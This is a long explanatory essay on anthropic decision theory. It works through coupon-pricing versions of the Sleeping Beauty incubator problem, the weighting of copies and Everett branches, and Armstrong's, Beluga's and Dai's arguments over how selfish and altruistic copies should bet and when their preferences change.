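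They argue that the real background population is far larger than the present human population, since it includes past people and animals, and perhaps aliens. If so, an average utilitarian who cares about all of them should pay almost £2/3 for the coupon. The critical level doesn't affect this price, because the second tails copy exists whether or not anyone buys. The price of £1/2 is then right only for average utilitarians who care about nobody but the copies, or who live in an otherwise empty universe.

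Tarsney and Thomas consider and reject the proposal that an averager should ignore everyone she can't affect. A copy-altruistic Beauty does ignore outsiders, but her average still includes copies she can't affect. If a calendar by the bed tells her it is Monday, she will pay only £1/3, because the average includes Tuesday's Beauty, whom a Monday purchase doesn't affect. If she left out Tuesday's Beauty, she would pay £1/2.

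Tarsney and Thomas also suggest that agents with non-additive values may be vulnerable to a new form of manipulation. In the coupon bet, a seller could get 60p from a thorough average utilitarian in an otherwise empty universe by first creating three strangers.

### Copying in stages

When the copying happens in stages, there is more than one way to average over the copies. Suppose a machine copies one person into A and B, and later copies B into B1 and B2. One way is to give A, B1 and B2 a third of the weight each once the copying is over. Another is to divide the weight equally at each split, so that A gets half and B1 and B2 get a quarter each.

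| | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the final copies | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average at each split | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two methods can rank options differently. Suppose the original person can arrange for A to receive £5 after all the copying, or for B1 and B2 to receive £3 each. Averaged over the final copies, the first option is worth £5/3, or about £1.67, and the second £6/3, or £2. Averaged at each split, the first is worth £2.50 and the second £1.50. In general, the rankings differ whenever A's payment is more than the payment to each of B's successors but less than twice as much.

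The two methods agree on the original coupon bet because every tails copy gains 1 − *x*, so any set of shares that adds up to one gives the same average. They disagree about other coupons. Suppose all three copies can buy, at price *x*, a coupon that pays £1 to anyone descended from B, and they must decide before they learn who they are. Buying is worth 2/3 − *x* averaged over the final copies, but 1/2 − *x* averaged at each split. The break-even prices, £2/3 and £1/2, are the same two as before, although this case involves no coin.

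Philosophers of physics have argued about the same two methods. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. The world branches, and each branch contains a version of the person who made the measurement. If she has bet on the result, some of her successors win and others lose, so she has to decide how much weight to give each.

*Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005) begins with an imaginary universe whose branches have no weight, size or anything similar to distinguish them. Wallace never published the paper, and he warns readers not to assume that he still endorses it. He first argues that an agent in this universe must treat the two branches of a split equally. Suppose the agent can bet either that a particle will decay or that it won't, and that paying him erases all trace of the decay and of his bet. Whichever bet he chose,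 the universe will then contain one version of him with the money and one without. If he cares only about what happens after the payment, he has no reason to prefer either bet, so each branch counts for 1/2 in his decision. The same argument gives 1/3 to each branch of a three-way split.

Wallace then considered a split in two stages. One coin toss produces a heads branch and a tails branch, and a few seconds later a second toss splits the heads branch in two. Weighting the branches equally at each stage gives heads on the first toss a weight of 1/2. But if a single three-way split had produced the same three branches, the two heads branches would have a combined weight of 2/3. The two histories lead to the same later universe, except for details the agent doesn't care about, so the agent should value a bet on heads equally in both. Wallace concluded that where such splits are common, no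 strategy satisfies all of his principles.

Someone who averages over copies has to give up one of these principles, and which one depends on how she averages. If she averages at each split, A's share depends on the history of the copying. It is 1/2 if the machine ran twice and 1/3 if it made all three copies at once, even if the same three people exist at the end with the same possessions.

If she averages over the final copies, history doesn't matter, but she is no longer indifferent to copying. Wallace raised this problem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). Suppose a measurement has two outcomes and a reward worth *r* follows one of them. An agent who gives every branch equal weight values the measurement at *r*/2. If the version of her who gets the reward then makes another two-outcome measurement, two of the three branches have the reward,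 and the value rises to 2*r*/3. Wallace assumes that the version with the reward doesn't care whether she makes the second measurement, and he argues that the original agent should not care either. In his view, an agent who counts branches has a conflict of interest with her own future selves.

A copy-altruistic averager can answer this objection, because her successors share her aim. Suppose A has nothing and B has £6, so the average is £3. If the machine copies B and each of B's successors has £6, the average rises to £4. The original person, A and B all want this, so nobody is in conflict with her earlier self. But they want B copied even though this would make neither A nor B any richer. They would still want it if the machine charged each of the three copies 50p.

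Wallace's other arguments against counting branches apply less well to a copying machine. He points out that quantum mechanics does not fix the number of branches, which depends on how finely one describes the world. Branching is also constant, so an agent who cared about the number of branches would have to track countless microscopic events. By contrast, anyone can count the people in an incubator's rooms. Wallace allows that a person who made a single copy of himself and sent it to do something dangerous might be callous but would not be irrational. He thinks such conflicts make rational action impossible only if they are everywhere.

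Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, likewise found that counting all the branches at each moment breaks the laws of probability. The probability of an outcome that has already happened can go from 1/2 to 2/3 just because its branch has split again. Dividing the probability equally at each split avoids this, and he thought it "if anything more intuitive". He rejected it for quantum mechanics because it conflicts with the Born rule, the standard rule for the probabilities of measurement results, and would allow faster-than-light signals. Neither objection applies to a machine that copies people.

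In quantum mechanics, each branch has a weight equal to the sum of its successors' weights. Wallace showed that such weights remove the contradiction, since no assignment of them makes heads and tails equal after the first split and all three branches equal after the second. Averaging at each split effectively gives copies the same kind of weights. But Wallace also asked why anyone should care about a branch's weight if it makes no difference to the hopes or fears of the people in it. His answer for quantum mechanics was that nobody there has a weight of her own to ignore, because any branch can be divided further. B1 does have a weight of her own, half of A's, though her life may be just as happy.

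## Two meanings of selfishness and the prices they give

A selfish Beauty gives her copies no weight and wants the coupon only if it makes her richer. If she buys at price *x*, she loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails. These amounts don't depend on which copy she is or whether the other copy buys.

For her the coupon is an ordinary bet, so her break-even price matches her probability of tails, which gives £1/2 under SSA and £2/3 under SIA. With common-aim agents, we could avoid choosing between the two rules by asking what Beauty would want on Sunday. But selfish copies want different things, so Armstrong's consistency principle doesn't cover them, and he needed another way to find their price.

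### Borrowing the averager's price

In his 2011 post, Armstrong noticed that a selfish copy's payoffs are the same as an averager's. Refusing the coupon is worth nothing to either, and buying it is worth −*x* on heads and 1 − *x* on tails. On tails, the averager averages two equal gains, while the selfish copy counts only her own.

He turned this similarity into a principle he called isomorphic decisions. Suppose two problems match in their setup, in which linked choices are open to the agents, and in how much utility each choice brings, and that everyone involved knows they match. The agents should then choose the same way in both. Averagers pay up to £1/2 for the coupon, so selfish copies should too.

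In the 2017 paper, Armstrong calls a version of this principle "irrelevant inside details". Decision theorists ignore most other details of a problem once they know the choices, the possible outcomes, and the outcomes' probabilities and utilities. With copies, they also need to know which combinations of choices are possible, since one copy can't accept an offer that the other refuses. Armstrong's principle is that no other details matter. He ranks it as the least intuitive of his three principles, and he needs it only for selfish agents.

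He expects causal decision theorists to object that the idea of linked decisions assumes evidential decision theory. He replies that they too would want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents could think of it as a deal that benefits all of them. The objection hardly matters in the coupon bet, because a selfish copy gains nothing from the other's purchase, and a causal decision theorist would therefore work with the same payoffs as anyone else.

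A puzzle that came up in the comments on the 2011 post gives the principle some support. An organiser has a group of ten people and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks one of them, chosen at random, to make a decision. If it lands tails, he asks nine. Each person he asks says "yea" or "nay" without knowing how the coin landed. A "nay" earns the speaker $700 either way, while a "yea" earns $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. Before the toss, a selfish member of the group values a policy of "yea" at

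1/2 × 1/10 × 100 + 1/2 × 9/10 × 1,000 = $455,

and a policy of "nay" at $350. Armstrong pointed out that an averager would value the policies at exactly the same amounts. "Yea" pays out $100 in total on heads and $9,000 on tails, and half the sum of those, shared among ten people, is $455. The figures agree because each person is equally likely to end up in any of the ten positions, so what she expects for herself is the average.

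All ten people in this puzzle exist however the coin lands. In the coupon bet, one of the copies does not exist if the coin lands heads, and it is less obvious what a selfish person should expect for herself when she might not have existed.

### Putting the tails copies in separate worlds

The reader Manfred proposed adding a second coin to the incubator as an objection to this principle. The second coin puts the two tails copies in separate worlds, which raises an averager's price from £1/2 to £2/3. If selfish copies must pay whatever averagers pay, a selfish copy's price has to rise as well. But she never cared about the other tails copy, so she seems to have no reason to change her price when the two no longer share a world.

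Armstrong responded by tightening the principle to require that the two situations have the same setup, by which he meant the same possible worlds with the same numbers of people in them. This stops anyone from carrying a price from one arrangement to the other. But the principle still applies within each arrangement, so it still implies that a selfish copy should pay £1/2 if the tails copies live together and £2/3 if they live apart. Someone who cares only about herself might reasonably ask why these prices should differ.

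Manfred also argued that matching the payoffs doesn't determine the price, because two decision-makers with the same worlds, choices and utilities can weight the worlds differently. The average happiness is −*x* in the heads world and 1 − *x* in the tails world. A decision-maker who weights the two worlds equally values the purchase at (1 − 2*x*)/2 and pays up to £1/2. One who weights each world by its population values it at (2 − 3*x*)/2 and pays up to £2/3.

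Armstrong replied that the weighted average of 1 and 1 is 1, whatever the weights. That is true of the two people within the tails world, but Manfred was weighting the worlds. Followers of SIA weight worlds by population, so the argument again depended on the choice between rules of probability, which Armstrong had set out to avoid.

### A gnome in each cell

Three years later, a forum user called Beluga resumed the dispute in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), arguing that Armstrong was wrong and that selfish people in the incubator should pay £2/3.

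Beluga began by noting that the people in the incubator didn't exist before the toss, so it makes no sense to ask what price they should have committed to. If they are utilitarians, we can instead imagine a benevolent creator inside the machine who programs a maximum price into the people it makes. A creator who shares their aim will choose the same prices as Beauty does on Sunday. But no creator can share the aims of two selfish people who want different things.

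So Beluga replaced the creator with gnomes. There are two cells, and a gnome is waiting in each of them before the toss. On heads, the incubator puts one person in cell 1 and leaves cell 2 empty. On tails, it puts a person in each cell. The gnomes don't know which cell they are in, because the people won't know either. When a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts that person's goal and gives advice about the coupon. Before the toss, a gnome's situation could turn out in four equally likely ways:

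| Gnome's cell | Coin | In the cell | Value to the gnome if people buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | A person | −*x* |
| 2 | Heads | Nobody | 0 |
| 1 | Tails | A person | 1 − *x* |
| 2 | Tails | A person | 1 − *x* |

The expected value of advising people to buy is therefore

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

which reaches zero at £2/3. The gnome gets the same answer if it waits until it sees someone. A person appears in three of the four situations, and two of those three are tails, so the probability of tails is 2/3.

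Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to ignore this advice. There seems to be nothing mysterious about the gnome's reasoning. It existed before the toss, it saw something that was twice as likely after tails as after heads, and it revised its probabilities in the usual way. (Beluga admitted that Armstrong had thought about these questions much more carefully, and that the argument probably had a flaw somewhere.)

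On this account, a selfish agent still resembles an averager, but the average covers different people. Three people might appear in the gnome's cell: the one created after heads and either of the two created after tails. If the gnome cares about their average winnings, buying is worth (−*x* + 2(1 − *x*))/3, or 2/3 − *x*. Armstrong's averager averages within each world, while Beluga's averages over everyone she might turn out to be, across both worlds.

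The gnomes give less reliable advice to people who care about one another. A gnome that waits to see a person and then adopts a total utilitarian's goal will recommend paying up to £4/5, which is too much, for reasons given in the discussion of double counting below.

### The gnome who meets nobody

Armstrong suspected that the gnome in the empty cell was responsible for the result. In the comments on Beluga's post, he changed that gnome and left the others alone. Suppose first that it doesn't exist, because the coin also decides how many gnomes there are. Then every gnome meets a person, and he thought their advice would be to pay only £1/2. Suppose instead that it exists but hates the person in the other cell. When that person loses *x*, it is pleased by the same amount, so the expected value of buying becomes

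1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × *x* + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *x*)/2,

and the gnomes recommend any price below £1. The gnomes who meet people have the same motives throughout, yet the recommended price can be 50p, 67p or anything up to £1. Armstrong took this as a sign that the £2/3 was an artefact of the number of gnomes and their motives.

Beluga replied that gnomes created after the toss are in the same position as the people, so they can't tell us anything we couldn't work out from the people alone. A gnome's advice is worth following only if the gnome shares the person's goal if she exists and is indifferent to what happens if she doesn't. The hateful gnome fails the second condition.

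The number of gnomes matters because a gnome is also uncertain about its own location. With two gnomes in each world, SSA and SIA give a gnome the same probabilities. Armstrong asked what would happen if heads came with 50 gnomes and tails with two. A gnome that follows SSA would then expect only a 1/50 chance of meeting a person on heads, so on meeting one it would put the probability of tails at 50/51. A gnome that follows SIA would still put it at 2/3. Beluga insisted on keeping the number of gnomes the same in both worlds, which prevents the original puzzle from arising again for the gnomes.

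Another comment in the same discussion proposed a more awkward gnome, which adopts the goal of the nearest person. If its own cell is empty, it cares about the person in the other cell. Buying then loses *x* in both heads situations, so the expected value of buying is 1/2 − *x* and the gnomes recommend paying up to £1/2. A reader who had defended Beluga's argument objected that this gnome cares about a world where the person it advises doesn't exist, and to which she is therefore indifferent.

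That objection is correct only if a selfish person is indifferent to such worlds. Beluga then argued the other side as an egoist who refuses to pay more than £1/2. The egoist cares about the person in her cell only because that person is herself. If the coin had landed the other way, someone else might have been in that cell, but that person would no more be her than the person next door is. The two don't share a past self either. Beluga wondered whether everyday selfishness might have no unique meaning in such cases, so that one coherent kind of egoist bets in line with SIA and another in line with SSA.

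Armstrong suggested dropping the gnomes, which he thought contributed little. He had compared selfish copies with averagers only in worlds where they exist, and the payoffs do match there. The new argument also compared them in worlds where they don't exist. He found this interesting and said he would think about it.

### A word that covers two objectives

He replied on 27 October 2014 in a forum post titled "'Solving' selfishness for UDT" (updateless decision theory). He accepted that the improved version of Beluga's argument was solid and no longer needed the gnomes, and then presented a second argument alongside it.

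Armstrong suggested giving the two possible people names. Each can then reason as Beluga wanted. On heads, the machine may have made either him or the other man, and he doesn't care what happens in a world where he was never made. That leads to a price of £2/3. But the names are only labels, and the two men are otherwise identical. So each can also reason that heads produces exactly one person like him, and that he sees no real difference between being that person and having a perfect copy exist in his place. That leads to £1/2. Armstrong supported the second argument by asking whether you would treat a friend differently if someone told you that she was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

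He concluded that asking which agent was truly selfish was pointless. Ordinary selfishness is a set of preferences about worlds in which each person has one body and one future, and both agents have those preferences. The agents differ only in how they extend those preferences to worlds with copies, which the everyday word doesn't cover. He compared "selfish agent" to "featherless biped", a partial definition that people mistake for a complete one. An earlier forum post, *Where do selfish values come from?*, had ended similarly, suggesting that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does.

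The post also narrowed Armstrong's 2011 result. He still had an argument that selfish copies could pay £1/2, but he now gave that price for only one of two objectives rather than for selfish agents in general.

### Beauty and Snow White

The 2017 paper sets the two objectives out side by side. Armstrong calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and supposes that they are identical apart from these labels. Tails creates both. Heads creates one of them, and each is equally likely to be the one. This gives three worlds, with the following values for Beauty if the copies buy:

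| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she doesn't mind what Snow White pays for coupons, even if Snow White is the only person in the world. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when they both exist, but if only one of them exists, she cares about that person, even if it is Snow White. Swapping the first two rows gives Snow White's own values.

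For the psychologically selfish Beauty, the expected value of buying is

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

so she breaks even at £1/2. For the physically selfish Beauty it is

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

so she breaks even at £2/3. At a price of 60p, the physically selfish Beauty expects to gain 5p by buying, and the psychologically selfish Beauty expects to lose 10p.

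Armstrong reaches the same prices by applying the principle of irrelevant inside details twice. The psychologically selfish column is identical to the average utilitarian's, so these two agents should make the same decisions. The total utilitarian's expected value is 1 − 3*x*/2. The physically selfish Beauty's is half that, and halving every utility doesn't change which choice is best. This second match is less exact than the first, because the two columns are proportional only if we combine the heads worlds. When only Snow White buys, the purchase is worth −*x* to the total utilitarian and nothing to the physically selfish Beauty.

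The two selfish columns differ only in that row. To isolate its effect, let *k* be the weight that Beauty gives to Snow White's gains and losses when Snow White is alone in the world. Buying is then worth

−*x*/4 − *kx*/4 + (1 − *x*)/2,

and the break-even price is 2/(3 + *k*).

| Beauty's attitude to Snow White, if only Snow White exists | *k* | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about her as she would about herself | 1 | £1/2 |
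| Cares half as much | 1/2 | £4/7 |
| Indifferent | 0 | £2/3 |
| Wants her to lose money | −1 | £1 |

The gnomes' prices fit the same formula. The value of *k* is 1 for the gnome that adopts the nearest person's goal, 0 for Beluga's gnome, and −1 for the hateful gnome. So the argument about the gnome in the empty cell was about how a selfish person should value a world that contains only her copy, and each gnome's price followed from the answer its designer had assumed.

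The gap between the prices widens with more copies. Suppose tails creates *n* people, including Beauty, and heads creates one of the same *n* at random. The probability that the coin lands heads and Beauty is the person created is then 1/(2*n*). If she is physically selfish, her price is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), or just under £1 for a thousand copies. The total utilitarian's price is the same, because counting the gains on tails *n* times has the same effect on the price as counting the loss on heads one time in *n*. A psychologically selfish Beauty would still pay no more than 50p, because she expects to exist, in the sense she cares about, in both worlds.

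### Learning that one exists

The calculation includes a world in which the buyer doesn't exist, but the price is the same if she starts from the knowledge that she does. Suppose Beauty is physically selfish, finds herself in a room, and somehow knows that she is Beauty. This rules out the world that contains only Snow White. The remaining worlds had initial probabilities of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so tails now has a probability of 2/3, and she pays up to £2/3.

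A psychologically selfish Beauty who can't tell whether she is Beauty or Snow White can instead say she has learned that someone of her kind exists. This was certain all along, so it gives her no evidence about the coin, and her price stays at £1/2. The case would be more complicated if she knew she was Beauty, and the next section covers what happens when selfish copies find out which one they are.

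This helps explain why the two prices match SIA and SSA. "I exist" is evidence for tails if "I" refers to a particular person who might not have existed under heads. If "I" refers to whoever exists, it isn't evidence either way. Armstrong has doubts about the first reading. He compares it to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who in it they will be. He finds it unclear whether people behind such a veil could also be ignorant of whether they exist.

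The physically selfish Beauty doesn't have to regard her own non-existence as bad, because any fixed value for it leads to the same price. The table uses zero. If she used −100, buying and refusing would each be worth 25 less to her. A reader of Beluga's post noted that the value would matter if her choice could affect whether she came to exist. She would then need a value for never having existed, which selfishness alone doesn't determine.

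She does need some fact that makes the heads person Beauty and not Snow White. Bostrom's incubator, as usually described, doesn't supply one. If the person it makes on heads is exactly like both of the people it would have made on tails, it is hard to say which of the two she is. In Beluga's story, Beauty is whoever appears in a particular cell, but the egoist objected that a room is a poor reason to identify with someone. A better answer might be a machine that has a separate stock of raw material for each person and uses only one stock on heads. People who think that a person's identity depends on her body could then use the material to tell which person was made. For the original incubator, the physically selfish objective may not be well defined, but the psychologically selfish one doesn't depend on which person she is.

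Armstrong named the two objectives after two theories of personal identity. One holds that a person survives through the continuity of her body, and the other through the continuity of her mind. But he uses the names to define what an agent wants, and deliberately leaves the theories aside. He thinks one should start with an agent's preferences and work out a useful notion of identity from them.

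### Half goodwill and half hostility

Armstrong also thought of selfishness as an equal mix of total utilitarianism and hostility, which at first seems to rule out £2/3. A hostile Beauty wants money for herself and wants Snow White to lose it. If *b* is Beauty's winnings and *s* is Snow White's, a total utilitarian values *b* + *s* and a hostile Beauty values *b* − *s*. The average is *b*, which is all that a selfish Beauty cares about.

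On tails, the copies win the same amount, so *b* − *s* is zero and the hostile Beauty gains nothing from the coupon. On heads, she is alone and loses *x*, so she should pay nothing. The total utilitarian pays up to £2/3. An agent who is half hostile and half total utilitarian should have a maximum price somewhere in between, so in the comments on Beluga's post, Armstrong gave this mix as a reason to think that selfish people should pay £1/2.

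This assumes that the hostile Beauty cares about whoever is alone on heads. She might instead be hostile to Snow White in every world, including the one that Snow White has to herself, where Snow White's loss of *x* would please her:

| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Hostile only when both exist | Hostile to Snow White everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
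| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | *x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | −*x*/2 | 0 |

If Beauty is hostile only when both copies exist, an equal mix of her and the total utilitarian has an expected value of ½[(1 − 3*x*/2) − *x*/2] = 1/2 − *x*. This is the psychologically selfish Beauty's expected value, and it gives a price of £1/2. If Beauty is hostile to Snow White everywhere, her pleasure at Snow White's possible loss on heads exactly offsets her own, and she is indifferent to the coupon at any price. Mixing her equally with the total utilitarian gives 1/2 − 3*x*/4, the physically selfish Beauty's expected value. This is half the total utilitarian's expected value, so the price is still £2/3.

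Both mixtures also match their selfish counterparts row by row. In the world where only Snow White exists, the total utilitarian's −*x* combines with −*x* to give −*x* in one case, and with *x* to give zero in the other. In a third version, Beauty's goodwill and hostility both lapse in any world without her. With this mixture she is again physically selfish and again pays £2/3, although with the goodwill half alone she would pay the gnome's £4/5.

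Beluga replied to Armstrong that three claims cannot all be true, however one writes them: that a total utilitarian pays up to £2/3, that selfishness is an equal mix of total utilitarianism and hostility, and that a hostile copy pays nothing. Beluga is right if "selfishness" means physical selfishness. But all three claims are true for a psychologically selfish Beauty, whose price is £1/2. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Armstrong again uses the hostile copy, but to describe only the psychologically selfish Beauty.

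## How selfish aims change when an agent is copied or learns where it is

A selfish copy may want one thing while she is unsure which copy she is, and something else once she knows. She would describe her aim as "the best for me" both times, but learning which copy she is changes whom "me" refers to. She can then disagree with her earlier self, and other people can make money from the disagreement.

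### Told which room she is in

Dai put a case of this kind to Armstrong in 2011. In this version of the incubator, the lone heads person is always in Room 1, and the two tails people are in Rooms 1 and 2. A selfish person learns that she is in Room 1. How much should she pay for a ticket that pays $1 on *heads*? (The coupon in earlier sections paid on tails.)

Armstrong answered with two calculations. Before she hears her room number, she can ask what price she would commit to paying if she turned out to be in Room 1. On heads she is certainly there, and gains 1 − *x*. On tails there is an even chance that she is in Room 2 and doesn't have to pay, so she expects to lose only *x*/2. The commitment is worth

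1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*/2) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

which is positive below $2/3. Once she hears that she is in Room 1, she can no longer hope to be in the other room. On tails she loses the whole of *x*, so the ticket is worth

1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

and she will pay only up to 50 cents.

Armstrong says the drop occurs because the news changes her utility as well as her information. Her utility in the tails world was the average of two people's fortunes before the news, and afterwards it is the fortune of the person in Room 1. An averager counts the person in Room 2 whether or not she is that person, so she would pay up to $2/3 both before and after the news.

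The selfish person's change of mind exposes her to a sure loss, whichever room she is in and however the coin fell. Suppose that before the room numbers come out, a bookmaker offers everyone a contract that obliges anyone in Room 1 to buy the ticket for 60 cents. By the first formula, the contract is worth 5 cents to her, so she will pay 4 cents for it. If she is in Room 2, she loses the 4 cents. If she is in Room 1, she buys the ticket for 60 cents, now thinks it is worth 50, and sells it back for 51, for a total loss of 13 cents.

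Armstrong accepted that the agent has this problem. She pays up to $2/3 if she keeps her commitment and up to 50 cents if she breaks it, and the bookmaker can exploit her only if she breaks it. Armstrong's consistency principle does not require her to keep it, because the principle makes an exception for agents whose preferences change.

This conflict arises only for the psychologically selfish person described in the calculations above, who expects to exist whether the coin lands heads or tails. A physically selfish person allows that on heads the machine may have made somebody else. The probability that the coin lands heads and she is in Room 1 is then 1/4, the same as for tails and Room 1. She would commit to paying up to 50 cents, and her limit stays the same after she learns that she is in Room 1.

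Learning a name can have the same effect as learning a room number. Go back to the coupon that pays £1 on tails, and to the two possible people, Beauty and Snow White. Suppose a psychologically selfish person who doesn't know which of them she is considers buying the coupon if she turns out to be Beauty. She values that commitment at

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/4 − *x*/2,

and would go no higher than £1/2. When she learns that she is Beauty, Beauty's winnings on tails count in full. The purchase is now worth −*x*/4 + (1 − *x*)/2, and her limit rises to £2/3. In both cases, the news doubles the weight of the tails world. That makes a ticket on heads less attractive to her and a coupon on tails more attractive.

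### A hundred people and one false report

Someone who follows SSA can avoid the conflict in Room 1. Learning that she is in Room 1 raises her probability of heads to 2/3, so she pays up to $2/3 both before and after she learns this. Armstrong's selfish person instead keeps heads and tails at 1/2 each, since both worlds contain someone in Room 1, and changes only what she cares about. Dai thought this had to be a mistake and gave an example without copies to show why.

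An experimenter recruits 100 people off the street and tosses a coin. She tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the remaining one the opposite. If you are one of the 100, are selfish, and hear "heads", most people would say you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads.

Dai argued that Armstrong's method gives 50 cents. In Room 1, Armstrong had averaged only over the people who might be "me", those who had heard the same news. Here those are the people who heard "heads". If the coin landed heads, there are 99 of them, and each gains 1 − *x* by buying, so the average gain is 1 − *x*. If it landed tails, there is one, who loses *x*. With the worlds weighted equally, buying is worth 1/2 − *x*.

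Armstrong did not recognise this as his view. He averaged over all 100 people, whether they had heard "heads" or not, and got

1/2 × 1/100 × [99(1 − *x*) − *x*] = (99 − 100*x*)/200,

which is positive up to 99 cents. Dai replied that this was a different average. If Armstrong averaged over everyone in the Room 1 case as well, the price there would be $2/3 and not the $1/2 that he had given.

Armstrong then offered a preliminary thought before the two moved to a private chat. He suggested that someone who averages only over people who heard "heads" should also take into account that hearing "heads" is far more likely if the coin landed heads. This brings the price back to 99 cents. But the same adjustment applies in Room 1. A psychologically selfish person is certain to be there on heads and has only an even chance of being there on tails, so her price would return to $2/3 and she would no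 longer change her mind. It is hard to see how Armstrong can make the adjustment in one case but not the other.

Dai also concluded, more generally, that without the adjustment, evidence affects an agent's bets only if it rules out a world altogether. If the universe is infinite and everything that can happen does happen somewhere, then somebody in every world makes each possible observation. No observation would then rule out any world, so evidence would never affect the agent's bets.

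A physically selfish person doesn't change her mind in either case. She asks how likely she herself was to hear the news in each world, which gives 99 cents here and 50 cents in Room 1. Dai likewise thought the better solutions would resemble SIA, although he admitted he still didn't know how to deal with copying or death.

### A gift to the other copy

Copying can produce the same kind of conflict even without an uncertain coin toss. In the discussion of his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai imagined an egoist who is about to be duplicated. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other copy.

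Before the copying, the egoist expects to become either copy with equal probability. If the chooser keeps the pleasure, the egoist's expected share is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. If the chooser gives it away, the egoist's expected share is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1. She therefore wants the chooser to give it away, and would sacrifice up to half a unit now to ensure that. After the copying, the chooser gets one unit if she keeps the pleasure and none if she gives it away, so she keeps it. She would keep it even if the gift were worth a thousand units to the other copy, though the egoist would have sacrificed up to 499.5 units before the copying to ensure that she gave it away.

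A common-aim agent has no such conflict. A total utilitarian compares two units with one, an averager compares one with a half, and both want the gift before and after. Nor does it help the egoist that copies think alike. The other copy has nothing to decide, so the chooser's generosity would not be a sign that she was about to receive anything. (If both copies had to choose, they would end up with two units each by giving or one each by keeping, and a selfish follower of evidential decision theory would give.)

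Dai concluded that an egoist who saw the copying machine coming would want to turn herself into some other kind of agent first.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considered how someone could program a selfish agent and found three ways in the theory of the time.

| Design | What the agent cares about | What it does as the chooser | Would it want to redesign itself? |
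|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Its own stream of experiences | Keeps the unit | Yes |
| Fixed description | Whoever fits a detailed description written in at the start | Depends on whom the description fits | No |
| Narrowing concern | Everyone at first, then only those who have seen what it has seen | Keeps the unit | Yes |

His example of a perception-based agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. An agent with a fixed description cares about the individual who fits it, as one feature of the world, and never revises it. If the description fits both copies, they share an aim and the chooser gives the other copy the pleasure. If it fits only one, both copies want that one to have the pleasure. An agent with narrowing concern stops caring about some people as it learns more. Armstrong's selfish Beauty behaves in much the same way, since she cares about both rooms until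 she hears "Room 1" and then cares about only one.

Dai tested stability with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950, but now it would only cost you $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of causal and evidential decision theory both refuse to pay, though they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss.

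In counterfactual mugging, a perception-based agent that sees tails refuses to pay because it gives the heads world a probability of zero. An agent with narrowing concern refuses because it no longer cares about a version of itself that saw heads. Before the toss, either agent would want to become one that pays. One reader thought counterfactual mugging might have no right answer and asked whether there was any other objection to the perception-based design. Dai replied with the copying gift example.

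The fixed description is stable, but Dai doubted that it could explain human selfishness, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, one reader suggested that a pointer would be enough. A computer file can contain an instruction to look at a certain place on the disk, which finds the right data as long as the file stays on the same computer. A brain could similarly pick out its owner without describing her. The proposal works well for a person with one body, but its implications for copying are less clear. If a technician duplicates the computer, each file points to the data on its own machine. In the same way, each copy of the egoist would point to itself, so the two would again want different things.

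Another reader argued that concern which seems to narrow is really concern for an individual picked out by a fixed description. On this account, the agent always had the goal of benefiting one particular individual but didn't know which one, and it learned more from each observation. Its goal never changes, so it has no reason to redesign itself. This interpretation works only if the agent thinks, before the copying, that just one of the two future copies matters. If it thinks that both matter, and that one of them will later stop mattering to the other, the disagreement remains.

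### Freezing and rewinding

An agent with narrowing concern that noticed the problem would convert its current values into a fixed description to prevent further change. The result depends on when it does this. An egoist who fixes her values before the copying still cares about both copies afterwards, so she gives up the unit if she becomes the chooser. If she waits until she is the chooser, she cares only about herself and keeps the unit. In Room 1, the price is $2/3 if the agent fixes its values before the news and $1/2 if it does so after.

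Dai pointed out that a person might instead decide that her values should never have changed in response to what she saw, and restore the earlier ones. The chooser would then give, even if she had made no plans before the copying. But it is hard to know how far back to go, because someone who restores the values she had before her first observation cares about everyone and is no longer selfish.

He also considered leaving the inconsistency alone, because a person might value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien to her. He did not choose among the three options. If the chooser judges them by her present values, she will freeze, and if she judges them by the values she had before the copying, she will rewind. So she can't settle the matter just by asking which option is best for her.

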